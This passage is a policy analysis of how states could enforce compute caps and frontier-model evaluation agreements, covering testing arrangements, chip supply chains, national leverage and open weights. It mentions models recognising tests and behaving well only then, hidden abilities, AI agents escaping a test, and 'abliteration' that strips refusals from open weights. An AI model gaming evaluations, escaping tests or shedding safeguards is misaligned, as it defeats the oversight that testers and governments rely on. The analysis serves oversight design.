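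The parties also have to agree on who does the testing. In the Scher draft, officials of the technical body run the tests at the body's own facilities or at monitored sites. Member governments may receive a summary but cannot access another country's model. Alternatively, each government could test its own developers' models and share what it learns. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China would both benefit from sharing advances in testing and safeguards. Sharing methods would be fairly easy, but accepting the other government's results would mean trusting a laboratory that answers to a rival.

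Confidential computing could reduce the need for trust. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the tester supplies encrypted questions. A secure chip decrypts them only for a program that both sides have examined. It releases only a short result, such as pass or fail, with a digital signature that shows which program ran. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break the current versions.

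Even a perfectly confidential evaluation would not reveal a model that the developer never submitted. A company could submit a harmless model for testing and keep a more dangerous one for its own use, and checks on its public products would not detect the second. To rule this out, inspectors would have to account for all the computing power that could have trained another model, including chips at undeclared sites. An agreement to evaluate unreleased models would therefore have the same detection limits as a cap on computing power.

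Tests can mislead even when inspectors have the right model. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers' questions or network address and arrange special answers, though confidential computing would make this harder. The model itself may also recognise a test, without any cheating by the company. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass, however secure the chip was. Testers can compare its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, but the most dangerous behaviour may be too rare to show up in a sample. They can also train the model further to bring out abilities it is holding back, but they need the weights to do this.

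A narrower agreement could require only that every model on public sale be the same one that passed the tests. This would be much easier to check because inspectors would not need to find hidden data centres. Anyone could compare an open-weight model's published file with the tested one. For a closed model, inspectors could rerun a sample of recorded prompts on the tested version and see whether the answers match. But the agreement would apply only after release, so it would not have covered the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July.

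## Which states could enforce a compute or an evaluation agreement

The tools governments have used on technology companies differ in whom they can hurt, how fast they work and whether they can make a developer run a test.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Speed | Help needed from allies | Ease of substitution | Risk of retaliation | Can it compel a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order to a home company | A developer based in the state | Hours | None | Foreign customers can switch models, but the developer cannot escape | Low | Indirectly, as the price of lifting the order |
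| Exit ban | People in the country, mainly its own citizens | Immediate | None | Staff can stay abroad | Low so far | Indirectly, as the price of permission to travel |
| Foreign direct product rule | Foreign factories and sellers that rely on American technology | Months to draft, then immediate | A lot, from chipmaking states and hosts | Hard now, easier as Chinese chips improve | High | Yes, as a licence condition |
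| Entity List | Suppliers of a named foreign company | Weeks or months | Some | Depends on how much American supply the company needs | High | Only through a settlement |
| Dollar clearing | Foreign companies and banks that need dollars | Days, once an order exists | Little | Hard for exporters, easier for companies with customers at home | High for large Chinese targets | Only as the price of removal |
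| Market access | Companies that sell in the market | Months or years | None outside the EU | A company can leave the market | High, from Washington | Yes, directly |

Only market access comes with a direct legal duty to test a model, though a chip licence can make testing a condition. The other tools take something away, so a government that wants a test has to offer to restore what it took away.

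The table omits ordinary domestic law, which is stronger than anything it lists. A government can order a company on its territory to test a model or stop a training run, and can arrest the managers if they refuse. How much a state could enforce therefore depends largely on which developers, chips and suppliers it has at home.

### Where the chips are and who controls them

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18% in all other countries. The American share is growing, and SUN MEDIA's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) reports Epoch's figure of 78% for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are slower on average. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports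 that China has only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres that companies had built or started by July.

Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The American share by location is similar, but it measures something different, because Microsoft owns chips in Europe and smaller companies own some of the chips in Texas. The owner is often not the user either, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. In September, Epoch launched a separate dataset, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), to estimate how much the leading developers use.

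Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, draw a similar distinction for the whole industry between where companies are headquartered and where the activity takes place. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in their map of the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, since its own companies hold one position and four are on its territory. They add that neither connection alone gives a government control.

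Suppose an American cloud company owns chips in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and rents them to a developer in Beijing. Malaysia can send inspectors into the data center or cut off its electricity. The United States can order the company to end the contract. Only China can order the developer to hand over its model for testing. A compute agreement could work if either Malaysia or the United States was willing to enforce it, but an evaluation agreement would need China's cooperation.

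In general, the handful of states that control the factories, machines and buildings needed for large-scale computing can enforce a compute agreement through any of the three. Evaluation requires access to a developer's model and staff, which the developer's home government can grant or block.

### The United States

The United States could enforce a cap on training at home without other countries' help, and that would cover about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. Officials could get most of the records they needed from five companies, because there are so few large owners. To enforce a cap abroad, the United States would need host countries to admit inspectors and Taiwan to share its records of new chips.

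The United States could also make American developers submit to testing. Congress would have to pass a statute to make testing a general duty, but the June order against Anthropic showed how quickly a developer yields even without one. American officials have no such power over Moonshot or DeepSeek and can test only the models those companies publish.

How believable the threat is depends on its target. Foreign chip buyers have good reason to take American export controls seriously, but the United States has mostly used them to protect its lead. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that a company that wants to sell H200s to China must show that the sale will not reduce the capacity available to American customers. A Chinese buyer would see a demand for safety testing as another attempt to slow it down.

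American developers have less to fear from enforcement, because their government has chosen a voluntary accord. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A president who agrees with them will find it easier to restrict computing power abroad, for example in Johor, Malaysia, than in the United States.

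### China

China's power over its own companies is at least as great. In November 2020, its regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in the world at that time, two days before trading was due to start. A government that can do this can also make an AI company such as Moonshot submit its models for testing.

Local officials in China may be less reliable than the ministries in Beijing at enforcing an agreement. During the country's campaign against smog in the 2010s, officials in Hebei province under-reported emissions to protect local steelworks, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a city that has attracted a famous AI laboratory have similar reasons to ignore an undeclared computing cluster. Using inspectors who do not answer to the people they inspect was the remedy in Hebei, and it is also the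 remedy for cheating by other countries.

Smuggling would also complicate a compute agreement. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. It made one estimate by counting chips that left legitimate supply chains and another by counting sales inside China, and found that the two overlapped substantially. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's computing power. China would have to declare these chips under the agreement, and each declaration would be evidence against whoever had sold them. Washington would probably have to offer an amnesty or accept a register that omitted the smuggled chips.

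China has little direct power over frontier developers abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in mainland China, so China has no market access to take away. Its threat to restrict rare earth exports is credible because it has done so before, but the resulting shortages fall on carmakers and toolmakers. That pressure could perhaps persuade the US government to drop a measure, but it could not make Anthropic run a test unless the US government decided to order one.

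### Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

Every advanced AI chip depends on companies in a few places. The shares below are rounded industry estimates, mostly from 2025. Taiwan's 70% share comes from the credit insurer Allianz Trade, as reported in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. That figure fits contract chipmaking better than chips as a whole.

| Supplier | What it makes | Approximate share |
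|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Chips designed by other companies | 70% of the world market, and nearly all packaging of advanced AI chips |
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | 100%, all from ASML |
| Japan | Machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop them | 90%, mostly from Tokyo Electron |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | 80%, from SK Hynix and Samsung |

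These governments could stop the supply of new chips but could not switch off existing ones, and some refusals would take effect sooner than others. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, chip output would suffer only after a year or more, because factories need that long to install a new machine and bring it into use. Refusing to service installed machines would reduce output sooner. Refusing to sell memory would act faster still, because chipmakers use some in every unit they make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year, and thinks the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

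Taiwan matters most for verification. Because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips there, Epoch can estimate each country's share from customs records. Officials with access to the factories' shipping lists could measure those shares far more accurately, chip by chip. But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not sign a treaty alongside it. The drafters would need a workaround, such as having TSMC report to the inspectors as a company. One precedent is the World Trade Organization, where China and Taiwan are both members, Taiwan having joined as a customs territory rather than a state.

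Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are all reluctant to act alone. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, but suspended the limits within days. The Dutch government backed down over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. South Korea has large memory-chip factories in China that Beijing could obstruct. In 2010, rare-earth shipments from China to Japan slowed after Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler, and Japan then released him.

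South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands would find it easier to act with the United States, partly because American export rules already cover much of their equipment and give them little choice. It is hardly conceivable that they would act against it. This makes a balanced agreement harder to design, because they are the only foreign suppliers who could physically limit American computing power. If South Korea stopped shipping memory, Nvidia's production would collapse within months. But South Korea, Japan and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, as the Netherlands does through NATO, and no American developer would expect them to risk that over a breached training cap.

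These states are in a weak position to enforce an evaluation agreement. ASML sells machines to chipmakers, which sell chips to Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies. A testing condition would have to be included in each of those contracts to reach the developer.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November several of these governments signed a statement on protecting AI supply chains. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), citing the State Department, lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Many reports give nine because they follow the Financial Times, whose list, as relayed in InternetUA's *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), omits Singapore.

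The declaration commits its members to:

- use a common framework to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, from manufacturing know-how to ports and power networks;
- work together to protect them from theft, disruption and hostile control;
- enforce their own national protections more strongly;
- reduce their dependence on single sources of supply.

The declaration also proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. The announced terms include no duty to test a model and no cap on training. The declaration also doesn't create a shared list of controlled technologies or a binding limit on exports to China, as the Chinese news site Guancha points out in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

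The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for the wider initiative, called Pax Silica. In August it invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system that would verify cargo cryptographically and use AI to flag suspicious shipments, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract, worth up to $50 million. Such a system could help inspectors follow chips from factory to data centre, but Panama is a strange place to start because AI chips usually travel by air.

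Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the four main chip suppliers, did not sign in San Francisco. Taiwan does belong to Pax Silica, which by June had grown to 24 countries plus Taiwan and the EU. Officials expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign within days, but it is unclear whether they have. Some EU members worry that Washington's rules are too broad and could limit their own technology policy. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, reports that the Commission signed the original Pax Silica declaration in June but confirmed that it was a political statement with no legal force.

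In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the usual criticisms of Pax Silica, that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still thinks it better placed than its alternatives. That may be right for denying chips to an outsider, but the group is a poor basis for a compute agreement with China, which would have to trust the group's inspectors. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) by calling the signatories "an exclusive small circle".

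### The European Union and Britain

The EU can enforce evaluation on its own against any developer that values European customers, which today means the large American ones. The Commission can credibly threaten a company like OpenAI as long as it does not expect the harm from American retaliation to outweigh the rule's benefits. The EU has much less to contribute to a compute agreement. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Germany, Britain and Japan as marginal in AI supercomputing. Europe's best asset is ASML, but the Dutch government decides on the company's export licences, and the Commission cannot order the government to refuse one.

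Britain, by contrast, is very good at testing models but has little power to require it. Caputo and colleagues called its AI Security Institute, then named the AI Safety Institute, the world leader in evaluating frontier models. They advised making it an arm's-length body, which would make its findings more independent of ministers. Foreign developers give the institute access voluntarily, and no British statute obliges them to continue.

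Parliament could require London-based Google DeepMind to give British testers access to its models. Britain's only real threat against the other developers would be to ban their models from the country. Caputo and colleagues expected much of Britain's economic gain from AI to come from specialised products and from putting models to use, so a ban would hurt British companies that build on American models. OpenAI would therefore have good reason to doubt that a British government would impose one. Britain would do better to lend its testers to a partner that can compel access. For example, the EU could demand a model under the AI Act and have British experts examine it, if the two agreed terms.

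Governments and companies have begun to form something like this partnership, at least on paper. On 9 November, six days before the San Francisco signing, nine governments and nine companies signed a separate declaration on evaluation. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

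They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public store of non-sensitive test methods and results. Developers agree to build in ways to shut a model down, even during training and internal use, which goes beyond most earlier promises. They also agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them ample discretion to refuse.

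The text relies on national authorities for enforcement. Of the companies that signed, only Cohere, Mistral and Synthesia have their headquarters in a country that also signed. Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and the United States did not sign. Neither did China, any Chinese developer, Google, Meta or xAI. Most of the signatory companies have therefore promised to obey standards overseen by competent national authorities, although their own national authority has made no commitment. France and the Netherlands can rely on the AI Act, but Japan and Canada have no comparable law.

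### Hosts of large data centres

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Malaysia can each send police into a data centre or have its power disconnected, so each could enforce a compute cap on its own soil if it knew what the chips were doing. It could not stop customers from going elsewhere. If Malaysia alone limited training runs, developers would rent in Thailand or Brazil, and Malaysia would lose the investment. A cap enforced by host countries therefore works only if they adopt it together, or if the United States makes it a condition of access to the chips they all need.

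The United States has already used export licences to get G42 to meet its security requirements. In November 2025 it approved direct sales to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, allowing each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Emirati and Saudi governments want many more, so they would probably accept a cap or a testing condition if Washington asked for one. They would be much less likely to enforce either against an American company if Washington objected.

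Malaysia's record suggests that a state's willingness to control chip exports may not be enough to enforce a compute agreement. Malaysia introduced permits for re-exporting high-end American AI chips in July 2025. But Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving. Differences in how the two countries classify and time their trade could explain part of the gap. If smuggling explains most of it, Malaysian customs missed about five-sixths of the trade by value, and a treaty body could not rely on Malaysia's declarations without checking them.

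Hosts have less influence over evaluation, because a developer can take its weights elsewhere once training ends. Singapore could contribute by housing a laboratory that neither the American nor the Chinese government runs, where developers from both countries submit models for testing. Singapore has its own AI safety institute, trades heavily with both countries and has organised joint testing exercises with other governments' institutes. The Chinese government may see it as less neutral because it signed the San Francisco Declaration.

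### If Washington and Beijing each policed their own companies

The United States and China together have nearly all the frontier developers and over 80% of the computing power. The obvious agreement is for each government to enforce the same limits at home. Each has more than enough power over its own companies, so neither would need to enforce the limits abroad. But if one government stopped enforcing them, the other could do little to make it start again.

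American law already denies China the best chips, so the United States can no longer threaten to withhold them, which was its strongest leverage. Washington could still tighten controls on rented computing power and weaker chips, but China has enough hardware to break a cap without either. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of its total, it had about two million by the end of 2025. Using 100,000 of them, or 5%, it could break even a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year. These chips are of many kinds and belong to many owners. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Assembling 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore take effort, but a government that had decided to race could do it.

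Broader economic pressure would hurt China more than the United States through semiconductors, since Epoch estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption of their supply. But China would respond by cutting off mineral supplies. Both governments have already suspended measures to avoid such losses, so neither can convincingly threaten the other over a training run.

What remains is the threat to leave. Let *b* be the value a government places on each month of mutual restraint, *g* the extra it gains from each month of secret cheating, *T* the number of months before the other side notices and leaves, and *H* the number of months the agreement would otherwise last. Cheating pays when

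(*b* + *g*) × *T* > *b* × *H*.

Suppose restraint is worth $1 billion a month and cheating adds another $4 billion a month. If both governments expect the agreement to last five years, cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than 12 months. If they expect the agreement to collapse within a year, two and a half months are enough. The formula ignores any lead the cheater keeps after being caught, so it probably understates the incentive to cheat.

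This gives both sides a reason to improve detection and to make the agreement look durable. But they last extended their trade truce by only two months, and neither would give up a year's progress in AI for a promise that short.

States could police each other more easily under a compute agreement than under an evaluation agreement. Breaching a high compute cap takes months at a large site, so *T* is fairly short. Under an evaluation agreement, one side might never learn that the other had approved a dangerous model or left one untested.

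American officials can also check Chinese models more easily than Chinese officials can check American ones. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so American officials can repeat a Chinese test on the same weights. The leading American models are closed, and Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from using its models. Beijing would reasonably ask for supervised access in return. Nuclear inspection offers a modest precedent. The United States and China each allow the International Atomic Energy Agency into some civilian sites, though as recognised nuclear powers neither is obliged to.

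### Published weights

None of the tools in the table can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. This matters more the better the published models are, and they are now very close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap to the true frontier is wider.

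Suppose an evaluation agreement covers only closed models, and a government keeps one off the market because it is too good at finding software flaws. Epoch's estimate implies that anyone could download a comparable open model about half a year later. The delay would be useful because defenders could repair the most exposed systems, but the test would not have stopped the public from eventually getting the same ability.

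To do better, an agreement would have to require the test before publication, which only the developer's home government can enforce. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so China is the most important state for enforcing this requirement. Its officials could do so without a new tool by making the automatic export licence for published weights depend on passing a test.

It is doubtful that China would want to restrict open-weight models, since free models have won Chinese companies users all over the world. If it did, developers elsewhere would still publish theirs. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier, so a Chinese rule without an American one would delay the open release of a given ability by perhaps three months. An American rule might face a First Amendment challenge, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether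 model weights count as speech.

The Paris Declaration acknowledges the risk of "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. It also acknowledges the importance of dealing with this risk while keeping the benefits of open development, but does not say how. A user can remove any safeguard that a developer trains into an open model, at far less than the cost of training the model.

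A compute agreement could slow the training of new open models and limit how many copies someone runs at once, but it could not stop a small group from running a single copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can hold the whole model and leave some memory for running it. Even the strict Scher draft would not monitor a cluster that small.
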